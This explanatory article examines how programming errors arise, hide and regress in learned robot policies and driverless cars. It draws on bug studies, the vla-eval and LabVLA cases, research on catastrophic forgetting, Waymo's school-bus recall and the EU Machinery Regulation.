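if force > 5 and phone_height > box_edge:
    lift(3)         # centimetres
    shift_right(2)  # millimetres
    try_again()
```

The third run succeeds, so the loop keeps the program. Three runs is far fewer than the 1,200 attempts RECAP needed to correct one T-shirt fold.

The loop corrects only the failures it detects. A program that fails 1 time in 20 will pass 20 tests in a row about 36% of the time. The model may also misjudge a run, as the vision-language models in the RoboReward tests often did, and so keep a bad program or try to fix a working one.

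The model can also repair the wrong thing. If the phone jammed because someone knocked the camera 2 mm out of place, shifting the phone 2 mm hides the real fault. The robot works until a technician straightens the camera, and then the two lines of code that shift the phone cause a regression. After a hundred such repairs, the program has a hundred special cases that may conflict, and the model can write them much faster than a person can check them.

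### A coach that never moves the robot

Tao and colleagues use a language model differently in CoachSI. They noticed that robot policies often perform single skills well but stall partway through a longer task. In a simulated kitchen, their two policies succeeded at single skills in 79.2% and 86.2% of attempts. But once a policy had stalled on a longer task, 97% of further attempts from that point made no progress within 320 time steps.

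Their coach is a vision-language model that looks at the camera images and picks the next step from a prepared list, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove." The policy receives that sentence in place of the full instruction and makes all the movements itself. In stalled situations, Tao and colleagues found that naming the correct next step made the robot 4.6 times as likely to complete it, a gain of 10.5 percentage points, from about 3% to about 13%. They conclude that the policy had the skill and lacked only the next step, but in most of these situations the robot still failed within 320 steps when given the right instruction.

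Keeping the coach during normal work lowered the robot's success rate across 18 long tasks from 47.4% to 41.9%. With the coach, the robot completed 28.7% of the attempts that it had failed alone, which added about 15 percentage points. It must therefore have lost about 21 points on attempts that it had completed alone. Some of this loss is chance, since the robot's policy does not act identically each time, but the coach evidently often interrupted the robot when it was doing well.

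Tao and colleagues therefore used the coach only to produce training data. They kept the coached attempts that succeeded, replaced the step-by-step sentences with the original instruction, and trained the policy on the result. Without the coach, the policy then succeeded in 59.3% of attempts. With the same amount of added data, human demonstrations gave 49.4% and the robot's own successes gave 51.9%. The best coach read the positions of objects from the simulator, which a real robot can't do. A coach that used only camera images gave 56.8%.

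Filtering by success removes the coach's harmful advice, but it requires a reliable way to tell whether each attempt succeeded. The simulator provided this here. In a real kitchen, a person or a reward model would have to judge each attempt, and nobody has yet tested CoachSI on a real robot.

### A fix in code and a fix in weights

After CoachSI's training, success at filling a kettle rose from 18.3% to 70.0% in kitchens that the coached attempts had not included. The training made small adjustments to a great many values over 3,000 rounds, and no line of code records what changed. By contrast, the rule for a jammed phone is four lines long and applies only when its condition is true. It does not help with a jammed lid, whereas a trained repair may help with related problems that nobody listed.

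An engineer can undo the four lines by deleting them, but undoing the kettle repair means restoring the old network and losing the improvements on other tasks. The engineer also has to test the retrained policy to find out what the training did. Tao and colleagues ran 1,080 attempts with theirs and found that it had improved on 14 of the 18 tasks.

The difference also matters to a regulator. In its December letter, NHTSA asked Tesla to describe every relevant modification in detail, explain how it relates to the traffic violations, and give evidence of its effect on safety. If Tesla edited a rule, it could show the old and new lines of code. If it retrained a network, it could list the added recordings and report how often the cars still ran red lights, but it might not be able to explain why the change worked.

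## Which programming errors remain in a learned robot, and why are they hard to find?

Tesla's network replaced more than 300,000 lines of code, but outsiders can't count the mistakes in the remaining code. Many other robot projects publish their code along with records of reported bugs and fixes, and researchers have sorted the bugs in several of these records by cause.

### 885 bugs in 80 projects

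Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Embodied Artificial Intelligence Robot (EAIR) Software Bugs*, examined 80 projects in which AI models control a robot's body. They began with 6,813 bug reports and proposed changes, plus 17,127 recorded code edits. They kept only bugs that did visible harm and that they could either reproduce or find pictures in the report showing how to reproduce. That left 885 bugs, and six researchers labelled each one with its cause, its symptoms and the part of the software it affected.

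| Part of the software | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Simulation | 230 |
| Control, including machine learning | 165 |
| Perception | 139 |
| Interaction, mostly grasping | 123 |
| Everything else | 228 |

The first four rows add up to 657 bugs, or 74%, in functions that set these robots apart from older ones. But Liao and colleagues attributed 767 of the 885 bugs to causes that occur in any kind of software. The most common was a variable with the wrong value (174 bugs), followed by missing or misused access checks (165) and incorrect calls to other software (124). The other 118 bugs had causes specific to such robots, for example an AI model whose output does not fit what the next component requires. Even among the 139 bugs listed as machine learning issues, 111 had ordinary causes.

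Ordinary mistakes also produced most of the dangerous behaviour. They caused 87 of 89 cases of unexpected movement, such as a jittering arm, and 35 of 42 conflicts and collisions, some of which happened in simulation. Liao and colleagues emphasise that robot-specific causes tend to have robot-specific symptoms. Their table supports this, since 83 of the 120 symptoms recorded for robot-specific causes were robot-specific, compared with 265 of the 720 recorded for ordinary causes. Even so, ordinary causes accounted for more than three times as many robot-specific symptoms.

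The study's percentages are only approximate. It lists 840 symptoms for 885 bugs and another 101 as unknown, and its text gives 316 robot-specific symptoms, while the rows of its table add up to 348. The totals need not match, because one bug can have several symptoms.

The choice of projects matters more, because Liao and colleagues could not include closed software such as that of Tesla's Optimus humanoid, and only nine of the 80 projects are commercial. A company that sells robots may test its code more thoroughly than a university laboratory does, or it may not publish its bugs. Requiring visible harm also favours bugs that are easy to notice. Crashes (170) and display errors (136) are the two most common symptoms, but few people would report a robot for fumbling slightly more often than it should. The bugs also include 92 mistakes in manuals, tutorials or comments, which do not directly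 affect how a robot moves.

The study also doesn't give the number of bugs per line of code or per hour of operation. So it describes the mistakes people make around learned robots, but it can't show whether they make fewer than before.

### Removed, kept and new

Studies of older systems suggest which errors learning could remove. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020), Garcia and colleagues classified 499 bugs from Apollo and Autoware, two open driverless-car systems that combine learned perception with a large amount of hand-written planning and control. The leading causes were wrongly implemented algorithms and wrong settings. Learning the planning as well could remove many of the algorithm errors, but comparing this study with that of Liao and colleagues can't show how many, because theirs has no category for such errors.

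Two other studies cover the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used set of tools that lets separate programs on a robot exchange messages. *ROBUST* (2024) collected 221 bugs from seven ROS projects and rebuilt the faulty version of each program so that others could study it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Interaction Bugs in ROS-based Software*, focused on bugs in the interactions between components. They found 364 in ten projects and took a random sample of 121.

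Twenty of the 121 bugs concerned how the robot perceives and reacts to its surroundings, and these are the most obvious candidates for removal through learning. In one, a wheeled robot was supposed to recalculate its path every second, but an error in its decision rules made it hesitate for a long time in front of a new obstacle. A policy that computes its next movement from the latest camera images has no such rule. In another, the programmers had left an object's shape out of the scene that the planner checks for collisions, so the arm could hit obstacles. A learned policy would not have this bug, but it would also lack the collision check.

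The other 101 bugs lay in the connections between programs (83) or between software and hardware (18). A single network could remove some of the connections between hand-written modules. The connections to cameras and motors would stay, along with mistakes like these:

- A program publishes laser readings under the name "laser_scan" while another waits for "scan". Both keep running, but no readings arrive. (Chen and colleagues use this to illustrate a type of mismatch that caused eight of the bugs.)
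- A steering controller treats a command for a position as a command for a speed.
- Someone cancels a task, the cancellation crashes the control program, and the robot keeps moving even after it has hit an obstacle.

None of these problems depends on whether a person or a training program produced the command. Most interruptions in the 96-robot fleet's fault log began in the computers or the network, which also suggests that such problems remain when robots learn their behavior.

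Training a robot requires its own program, which can also contain errors. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam et al., 2022) classifies the errors people make when they write software for learning by practice, based on 761 discussions and bug reports.

One well-known error of this type is failing to mark the end of an attempt for the training program. Suppose the packing robot loses one point per step and needs about 900 steps, so its value function should predict −900 at the start and 0 once the lid is closed. Many training programs calculate the value of a moment from the value of the next one. If nobody marks the end, the program treats the start of the next attempt as the moment after the lid closes, and trains the value function to predict −900 for a finished box. Finishing then looks no better than starting again, and the program reports no error. The wrong success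 checks in simulated benchmarks are also new in this sense, because a hand-programmed robot doesn't learn from its test results.

### One wrong setting

Some of the clearest examples of silent bugs come from *vla-eval* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which presents a program that makes testing easier by running many vision-language-action models on many simulated benchmarks. To check that the program worked, the researchers ran six published systems and tried to reproduce their reported scores. They eventually came close in most cases, but found along the way that a single setting could have an enormous effect on the score.

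| Mistake | Effect on success |
|---|---|
| Robot's own position read from the wrong source | 97.8% fell to 42% |
| Absolute and relative movements confused | 0% |
| Rotations written in a different form, long tasks | 95% fell to 56% |
| Rotations written in a different form, tasks with varied goals | 97% fell to 83% |
| Gripper position missing from the input | 30–55% fell to 0% |
| Camera image not cropped | About 3 percentage points lost |

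The confusion between absolute and relative movements is easy to follow with one joint. Suppose an elbow stands at 30° and should reach 32° in four steps. A policy that outputs absolute angles sends 30.5, 31, 31.5 and 32. If the controller takes these as amounts to add, the elbow's targets become

$$30+30.5=60.5,\qquad 60.5+31=91.5,\qquad 91.5+31.5=123,\qquad 123+32=155.$$

If the policy sends absolute angles to a controller that expects changes in angle, the elbow's target can move 125° in four steps, when the elbow should have moved only 2°. At ten steps a second, this takes 0.4 seconds. In the reverse case, the policy sends 0.5 four times to move the elbow half a degree further each time, but the controller treats 0.5 as an absolute angle, so it swings the elbow back to 0.5° and holds it there.

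Each of these numbers is a valid angle, so the software doesn't reject it. The movement can also look reasonable when the angles are near zero. If the elbow starts at 0° and should reach 2°, the absolute commands are 0.5°, 1°, 1.5° and 2°, and adding them up moves the elbow to 5° instead. An engineer who saw that might conclude that the policy needed more demonstrations.

The rotation bug is subtler because both versions were mathematically correct. Turning a gripper 200° clockwise leaves it in the same orientation as turning it 160° anticlockwise. One program would record that rotation as 200 and another as −160. A programmer who tested the conversion by checking the resulting orientation would find no mistake, but the network was receiving numbers in a different form from those it had learned from.

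An outsider can sometimes do little about an error like the missing gripper position. GR00T takes this position as an input, but only an internal version of the simulator supplied it. The crop for OpenVLA was also undocumented, as the paper on the model does not mention it. Liao and colleagues found a similar problem in developer documentation, which in 43 of their 80 projects was not accurate enough about how to define and initialise important variables.

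### Dividing by 32 instead of 8

A mistake can also be in the training program rather than in the robot itself. In *LabVLA*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a policy for laboratory work such as pouring liquids and pressing the buttons on instruments. They wanted to train one network on recordings from different robots, whose commands contain different numbers of values, so their program extended every command to 32 values by adding empty ones. A typical one-armed robot used only eight.

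Early versions averaged the error over all 32 values. The empty ones contributed no error but still counted in the division. If the squared errors of the eight real values add up to 0.8, the program calculated

$$\frac{0.8}{32}=0.025\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad\frac{0.8}{8}=0.1.$$

The training signal was therefore a quarter of its intended size. Ren and colleagues describe this as equivalent to setting the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the network's values, four times too low. The program printed no warning, and the number that engineers watch during training looked four times better than it should have.

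The equivalence is exact only for the simplest training methods. LabVLA used AdamW, a common method that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the training signal, which should cancel much of a constant factor. Other settings, such as the cap on unusually large signals, may therefore explain part of the effect. Ren and colleagues still took the effect seriously enough to treat any such change as a change to the training method and to test the policy again by running it.

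Their software also had to work around a silent fault in a library written by someone else. In older releases, a function that was supposed to install a faster version of one calculation did nothing. A program that called it would run correctly, but without the speedup its programmers believed they had added.

None of the cases in this section so far comes from an accident investigation. Choi and colleagues found theirs while testing in simulation, and Ren and colleagues found theirs during development. These cases show how much a single setting can damage a policy, but not how often such mistakes reach robots at work or whether they have hurt anyone.

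### No correct answer to compare with

A programmer can test a function that converts millimetres to metres by giving it 500 and checking that it returns 0.5. A learned policy can't be tested this way because it has no single correct output. If it receives three camera images of a phone on a table, thousands of different movements would be fine, and a diffusion policy may choose a different one each time. Engineers therefore test the policy by counting how often it succeeds, which is an imprecise way to find bugs.

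The crop that Choi and colleagues first left out is a good example. OpenVLA succeeded in about 76% of attempts with the crop and would have succeeded in about 73% without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance, an engineer needs roughly 3,300 attempts with each version. At 50 seconds per attempt on a real robot, that takes 46 hours per version, so most teams would never notice the error.

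Choi and colleagues also had someone else's published score of near 98% to compare with, so they knew that something was wrong at 42%. Most engineers have no such score. If a team trains a new policy for its own factory and the robot packs 42% of phones, the team may reasonably conclude that the task is difficult.

### Training around a mistake

Training can hide a bug until someone fixes it, as with the swapped wrist cameras. Something similar happened with LabVLA. When the team corrected the division by 32, fine-tuned policies performed worse until the team chose a new learning rate, presumably because the old rate had been picked to work well with the bug. An engineer who made only the correction and saw success fall could reasonably have put the bug back.

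Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Taming VLAs Under Robot Execution Errors*, developed a method that keeps adjusting a policy while the robot is in use. It measures how far the robot's movement deviated from the policy's command and trains the policy to subtract that deviation from its commands. This raised average success by more than 30 percentage points on each of two real arms with different histories of use.

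The method is meant for physical causes such as wear and heavy loads, and it needs no information about which cause is at work. That is convenient, but it also means that the method would probably treat some programming errors in the same way. Suppose a technician enters too small a weight for the gripper in the controller's settings, and a command to move down 10 mm moves the arm 12 mm. The method measures a difference of 2 mm and trains the policy to command 8. If another technician later enters the correct weight, the arm stops 2 mm short until the policy has adapted again. To anyone watching, the correct setting seems to have broken the robot. (Lee and colleagues did not test this situation.)

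### Many suspects and no line number

When a hand-written program crashes, the error message usually gives a line number, but when a learned robot places a phone badly, the cause could be the policy, the data, a training setting, the camera software or the controller. Liao and colleagues found a related difficulty in the 118 bugs with robot-specific causes. In 47 of them, several causes contributed to one symptom, and in another 32, one cause produced several symptoms. Only 39 had a single cause and a single symptom.

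Changes in the training data can easily hide the effect of a bug or be mistaken for a bug. In a beaker-carrying task, a larger and more varied training set raised LabVLA's success rate from 60% to 86%, and Ren and colleagues judged this the largest factor in their results on that task. If a team adds data and introduces a bug in the same week, the success rate may still rise, and nobody will look for the bug.

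Finding a fault by trial is also slow. Programmers who know that something broke within the last 16 changes can test the version in the middle, rule out the half without the fault, and repeat, which takes four tests. For ordinary code, each test might take a minute. If the fault is in the training program, each test requires training the policy again. A round of RECAP takes about 200 hours on one processor, so four tests of that length would take about 800 processor-hours. After each one, the engineers would still need enough robot attempts to tell a good version from a bad one.

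### Planting bugs on purpose

Since engineers can't avoid testing by success rate, they need to know which bugs their tests would catch. They can find out with mutation testing, in which a program makes copies of the software, plants one known bug in each, and runs the tests on every copy. If the tests detect 13 of 20 planted bugs, the score is 65%, and the other seven show what kind of test is missing.

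*muPRL* (2025) adapts this to reinforcement learning by planting mistakes modelled on real ones from public code. In experiments on simulated control problems, the planted mistakes distinguished strong test-generation methods from weak ones. This is useful for measuring the quality of tests, but it does not find the bugs already in the program.

The method also takes a lot of computation for large policies. Two training runs of the same correct program give somewhat different policies, so one bad result does not prove that the tests caught a mistake. Testing twenty planted mistakes with ten training runs each would take 200 runs. The policy may also learn to work around some planted mistakes during training, and then no test of its behaviour can detect them.

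Planting a mistake after training takes much less work, because it requires more attempts but no retraining, and it would suit bugs like those in vla-eval. An engineer could take a finished policy, swap two inputs or change how rotations are represented, and see whether the usual tests catch the mistake.

### Checking the program against rules

Some programming errors can be found without running the program. Nikanjam and colleagues wrote DRLinter, a checker that reads a reinforcement learning program, builds a simplified model of it and looks for patterns that are nearly always wrong. On 21 faulty programs, it found 75% of the faults and raised no false alarms. The set was small and included programs in which the researchers had planted the faults.

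A checker of this kind compares a program with how reinforcement learning programs should look in general. It can't determine whether a particular arm expects absolute or relative angles, because both are normal. That requires a rule about the particular robot, such as one rejecting any command that would turn the elbow by more than 5° in one step. This rule would immediately stop the jump from 30° to 60.5°, but it would miss the elbow that started at 0° and ended at 5°, since its largest single step was 2°.

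Other rules can expose bugs that would otherwise go unnoticed. *FluxVLA Engine* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform for training and running robot policies, led by the robot company LimX Dynamics. If an engineer specifies a dataset version and that version is missing or different, the program does not load the data. The software also compares the arrival times of sensor readings and reports old or badly matched ones before the policy can use them. LabVLA's program checks at the start that a necessary library is installed, because otherwise a large training job might run for tens of minutes before crashing.

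Like hand-written movements, these rules cover only what someone thought of, but an incomplete list of checks does no harm by itself.

### Following the numbers

Choi and colleagues found all their bugs by comparing intermediate values with those from the original software, which was known to work. To do this, one gives both programs the same camera images, robot position and instruction, then compares the numbers after each stage, such as the resized image, the robot's position as the network receives it, the network's output and the final command. For policies that start from random noise, both programs must also use the same noise.

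With the rotation bug, for example, the images would match, but one program would show 200 where the other showed −160. The fault lies, or at least becomes visible, at the first stage where the numbers differ. A single comparison can therefore reveal a fault that thousands of attempts might not, and nobody has to judge whether the movement was good.

Supplying the missing gripper position and applying other patches raised GR00T's success on one benchmark from 0% to 59.7%. This was 8 points below its published score, so either some difference in setup remained or the published figure was hard to repeat for another reason. On another benchmark, Choi and colleagues measured 97.7% success for π0.5, within a percentage point of the published figure.

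A team without a working original can still run some checks with its own recordings. Engineers can send the recorded commands from a demonstration through the software that will control the robot to see whether the arm repeats the demonstration. If the software confuses absolute with relative movements, the arm will immediately move incorrectly, and the policy can't be the cause because this test doesn't use it. Engineers can also pass images from the training data through the software that will supply the policy's input on the robot, and check that the finished policy's commands are close to the recorded ones. Neither test would detect a mistake that was already present when the team made the recordings.

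### Keeping the settings with the model

Many of these bugs arise when someone moves a trained network from one program to another without its settings. The network is a file of numbers, which may not include the order of the cameras, the format for rotations, or the scale of the outputs.

The scale of movements is especially easy to get wrong. Training programs usually convert movements to a common range, and the robot's software has to convert them back. If the network outputs 0.8 and one unit stands for 5 cm, the gripper should move 4 cm. If the software uses the scale from another dataset, in which one unit stands for 10 cm, the gripper moves 8 cm instead. The rescaling error in Toyota's study was of this type.

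FluxVLA's standard training therefore saves the network together with the full settings of the run and the numbers used to convert its inputs and outputs. The software that later tests the policy or runs it on a robot reads them from the same package, so no one has to copy them by hand. The platform's optional reinforcement learning route restores its networks differently, and Li and colleagues caution that the guarantee does not automatically extend to it. Most of the vla-eval cases involved a step that the original developers knew about but the next user did not, which suggests how useful this packaging can be.

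Packaging preserves wrong settings along with right ones, and it covers only what software can record. Li and colleagues point out that a command with the right number of values can still move the wrong joint or use the wrong physical scale. They leave collision avoidance and force limits to the robot's own controller and the people who install the robot. A package can record that the first image comes from the left wrist camera, but not whether a technician has plugged that camera into the correct socket.

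## Does a corrected mistake stay corrected?

Once an engineer corrects two swapped camera plugs, they stay correct until somebody moves them. A code fix is nearly as stable, because the engineer can search for every other part of the program that uses the changed line. Retraining, however, adjusts values that all the robot's skills depend on, so teaching the packing robot to free a jammed lid may change how it grips the charging cable.

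### How new training erases old skills

A policy with only two adjustable values shows how this happens. Suppose it calculates the force of a grip in newtons as

$$F=wx+b,$$

where $x$ is 2 for a phone and 1 for a paper cup. Training on phones has left $w=3$ and $b=0$, so the gripper holds a phone with 6 newtons, which is correct. The engineers now train the policy on cups alone, which need 1 newton. The policy starts at 3 newtons, which would crush a cup. Both values affect the cup equally, so training lowers both by the same amount until $w=2$ and $b=-1$. The cup now gets 1 newton, but the phone gets $2\times2-1=3$ newtons and slips out.

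Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. The policy could represent both skills, since $w=5$ and $b=-4$ give 6 newtons for the phone and 1 for the cup. Training did not find those values because the new data contained no phones.

The simplest remedy, experience replay, is to mix some old recordings into the new data. Another is to start again from the original broadly trained model in each round and train it on everything collected since, as RECAP does. This second method takes more computing as the number of recordings grows.

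A third remedy leaves the original network alone and trains a small module that adds to it. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. If $W_0$ is a block of the network's values, LoRA uses

$$W=W_0+BA,$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two much thinner blocks and only these two change in training. For a block of 4,096 by 4,096 values, or nearly 17 million, $B$ and $A$ might have 32 columns and 32 rows. Together they contain about 262,000 values, or 1.6% as many. As long as nobody merges the module into the network, an engineer can undo the change by removing it. While the module is attached, though, it can affect everything the robot does.

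### Do large robot policies forget?

In *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026) taught π0.5 five tasks, one after another, on a real robot arm, using 500 demonstrations of each. The table shows scores after training on the last task, out of 100, with credit for partial completion.

| Task | Trained on this task alone | In sequence, new data only | In sequence, with replay |
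|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Second | 97.5 | 0 | 95 |
| Third | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| Fourth | 52 | 32 | 96 |
| Fifth | 85 | 85 | 95 |
| Mean | 86.9 | 31.4 | 97.2 |

Without replay, the robot's scores on the first four tasks fell by an average of 81 points from their level just after it learned them. The result was similar for five two-armed tasks. Replay prevented the loss even when the engineers kept only 2% of the old recordings, as long as the robot trained on them often enough. When only one training batch in twenty came from old tasks, scores on those tasks fell by 21 points.

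Training on all five tasks at once, with the same amount of computing, gave an average of 82.6, well below the average for replay. Zhu and colleagues think the skills interfere with each other when a network learns them together. The result might have been different with more computing.

In simulation, large pretrained models need less replay of old training data than small networks do to retain earlier tasks, but they still need some. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) compared two large models, π0 and GR00T N1.5, with small networks that had no earlier training. With 2% of the old data for replay, success on earlier tasks fell by 10 to 20 percentage points for the large models and 40 to 50 for the small networks. With 20%, the large models forgot almost nothing. Without replay, π0 lost about 70 points on one set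 of tasks and GR00T about 75. Some of the lost skills came back after a few steps of fine-tuning, so the network had evidently kept part of what it seemed to have forgotten.

*Towards Human-like Physical Intelligence* (2026) also found large losses when a policy learned ten simulated tasks in turn without replay. By the end, its success on each of the first nine tasks was 32 to 100 points below its best on that task.

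The main disagreement comes from *Simple Recipe Works* (Hu, Shim and colleagues, 2026), which trained large policies on one simulated task after another without replay and found almost no forgetting. The average loss was 0.3 points on one set of tasks and 1.0 point on another, while a third set showed a small gain of 2.4 points. The policies learned by practising with a reward, and training changed only the LoRA modules. Removing the LoRA, the practice or the large pretrained model caused considerably more forgetting. Reinforcement learning mostly makes a policy do more of something it already does sometimes, so it probably disturbs other skills less than copying someone else's movements would. *Towards Long-Lived Robots* (2026) also uses reinforcement learning to limit forgetting, with a reward for short runs of movements. Engineers can calculate this reward without having the robot practise.

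Zhu and colleagues give three reasons to distrust the optimistic results from simulation. The simulated tasks resemble each other more than real jobs do, and some may have been in the models' original training data. The experimenters also calculated the scale of the movements from all the tasks in advance, including ones the robot had not met yet, which a factory can't do for a product that nobody has designed. But Zhu and colleagues' robot learned only by imitation, so their experiment doesn't test Hu and colleagues' recipe. For a factory that teaches by demonstration, the evidence clearly favours keeping the old recordings.

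### Covering similar cases without damaging others

A fix can cover too little or damage something else, and a method that protects against one of these failures can make the other worse. Hu and colleagues also tested a method that gives every task its own separate module. This method caused no forgetting, because later training never changed an earlier module. But it did not improve performance on tasks outside the training, whereas a single shared module raised success on those tasks by 3 to 6 points.

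The same trade-off applies to repairs. If engineers put the repair for a jammed phone lid in a module that the robot uses only for phone lids, it can't worsen the robot's handling of cables, but it also can't help with a jammed battery cover. A repair in the shared network might help with the battery cover but also worsen the handling of cables.

Even when a robot stops making a corrected mistake, engineers have to test separately whether the correction works in similar cases and whether the robot has become worse at other tasks. RECAP's success with one orange T-shirt, for example, doesn't show what the robot would do with a blue shirt, or whether it still folded shorts as well as before.

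### Regression tests, and how they wear out

Programmers rerun a stored set of tests after every change to catch anything the change has broken, a practice called regression testing. One run of each test is enough for most ordinary code, but not for a robot policy, which can succeed once and fail the next time from what looks like the same position.

Suppose the old and new versions each succeed in 90% of attempts, with chance alone deciding which ones. If engineers run both from the same starting positions, the new version will fail where the old one succeeds in $0.9\times0.1=9\%$ of cases, even though it is no worse. The reverse will happen equally often. A real regression makes the first kind of case more common than the second. If the new version fails in 30 cases where the old one succeeded, and succeeds in 12 where the old one failed, chance would produce a gap that large less than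 1% of the time.

Such tests take a long time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in one skill's success rate from 95% to 90%, engineers need about 435 attempts with each version if they test the versions separately. At 50 seconds per attempt, each version needs six hours of robot time for one skill, or about five days for 20 skills. Testing 20 skills at the usual 5% significance level also carries a 64% chance of at least one false alarm.

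A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative the more engineers use it. Suppose they train 20 versions that all have a true success rate of 80%, test each one 50 times, and keep the best. By luck alone, the winner will score about 90%. If they test the winner again, its score will probably fall back to around 80%. Engineers also see which tests the robot fails and record new demonstrations for those situations. After a year, the robot may handle every tray in the test set and still be no better with the trays that customers send.

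One remedy is to hold back some tests during development and run them only before a release. Another is to change the starting positions regularly and add a new test for each fault found in operation. Even then, the tests cover only interactions that somebody thought to include. In 2025 Waymo, the driverless taxi company, found an interaction that its tests had evidently missed.

### Waymo and the school buses

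In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. Waymo's cars also had features meant to keep them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including buses. On 20 August 2025 the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do, and by mid-September most of the fleet was using it.

Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that, after the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could drive on while the stop arm was still out because its software classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The features for keeping out of the way were older than the release, but they caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. This was a regression caused by a change to a different part of the software.

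On 22 September, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped beside a school bus and then drove around the front of it, close to students getting off. Nobody was in the car to intervene. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after seeing a media report. The regulator noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and judged it very likely that similar incidents had occurred (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, NHTSA, 2025).

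Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and between 5 and 17 November the company sent a fix to all 3,067 affected cars. The new software puts staying stopped for a school bus ahead of keeping out of the way. The fault looks like a programming error by the rough test for them, because the repair changed which of the two aims comes first. But the recall report doesn't identify which of the parts involved were learned. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the behaviour and no collisions. It filed the recall on 10 December, after every affected car had the fix.

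The school district in Austin, Texas, counted five more illegal school bus passings after Waymo wrote on 5 November that its updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update, but that can't explain the later violations. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas* mentions one on 1 December, and Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* (2026) reports others on four dates from 11 December to 12 January, by which time the district had counted 24 in total.

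In early December, the district lent Waymo seven buses and a car park for four hours of tests. The district's transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations happened after that. Waymo said the two sides had also collected data on different patterns of bus lights, which suggests that trouble recognising the signals may have been part of the problem.

The violation on 12 January had at least one cause that the November fix could not have removed. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), says that the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car then passed the bus while children were boarding. Five cars with human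 drivers also passed it.

The original fault may therefore have stayed corrected while other causes led to the same violation. But the car's software sent the question and then acted on the wrong answer, so the human mistake isn't a complete explanation. Nearly six weeks earlier, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA had asked Waymo how its cars and its remote assistants each decide whether a car may proceed past a stopped bus.

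In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy was adequate, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), a Reuters report, NHTSA found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after the fix was complete. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026.

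The fix may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of those NHTSA counted came after it. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the repair was complete, while nearly a year passed between the repair and the query. Even at a quarter of the earlier rate, more incidents would have occurred in that year than in the two months. Outsiders can't calculate the actual rates because the total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Neither NHTSA nor the NTSB has yet reached a conclusion about the causes. The NTSB opened its investigation in January 2026 and expected it to take 12 to 14 months, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*.

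### One lesson for the whole fleet

An assistant chief in the Austin school district's police department told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received a violation for passing a school bus in the first half of the school year did not receive a second. The comparison with Waymo's 24 is a little unfair, because its fleet drives much further than any one person. But a person who learns from a fine improves only their own driving, whereas Waymo can give thousands of cars the same correction. Its November fix reached all of them in 12 days, and no owner had to take a car to a garage.

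Machines in a fleet also share mistakes. NHTSA's recall report estimates that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect. Thousands of human drivers have different bad habits and don't all pick up a new one in the same month. Learning robots carry the same risk as the cars. In the 96-robot study, practice in the smallest groups produced a worse policy, which every robot in the group used.

Companies limit the risk by sending an update to a few machines first, but this catches only frequent faults. Waymo's fleet received the 12 citations within 50 days, while driving roughly 14 million miles, or about one citation per 1.2 million miles. If Waymo had first tried the August release on 1% of the fleet, those cars would have driven about 20,000 miles a week and received a citation about once in 60 weeks. Other violations no doubt went uncited, and engineers who reviewed every encounter with a bus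 would have noticed the problem sooner. But someone would first have had to suspect that a change to the software's predictions could affect how the cars behave around buses.

A fleet's operator can also restrict every machine at once while engineers look for a repair. NHTSA (2026) describes a recall of Waymo cars that could drive into floodwater on faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps across the fleet by 20 April 2026, before it had a permanent remedy. When another fault let cars enter closed freeway construction zones, Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime, according to NHTSA. Austin's school district wanted a similar restriction while its buses were running, but Waymo refused.

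### What European law asks of machines that change

American regulators dealt with Waymo's update after it had gone wrong. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, sets conditions in advance for factory robots and many other machines, but not for ordinary road vehicles. As adopted, it applies from January 2027.

The strictest procedure covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning. A manufacturer can't certify these itself and must have an independent body assess them. A network's purpose determines whether it is a safety component, so one that detects people and stops the arm qualifies, but one that only decides how to pack a phone does not. The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so it is arguable whether the term covers a network that engineers train once and then freeze.

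The Regulation also requires that a machine with self-evolving behaviour stay within its defined task and space, and that people be able to correct it at any time. The manufacturer must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The packing robot could therefore keep learning better grips, but it could not raise its speed limit near people. The machine must also keep a record of its safety software versions for five years after each upload, which would help investigators find the update that introduced a fault.

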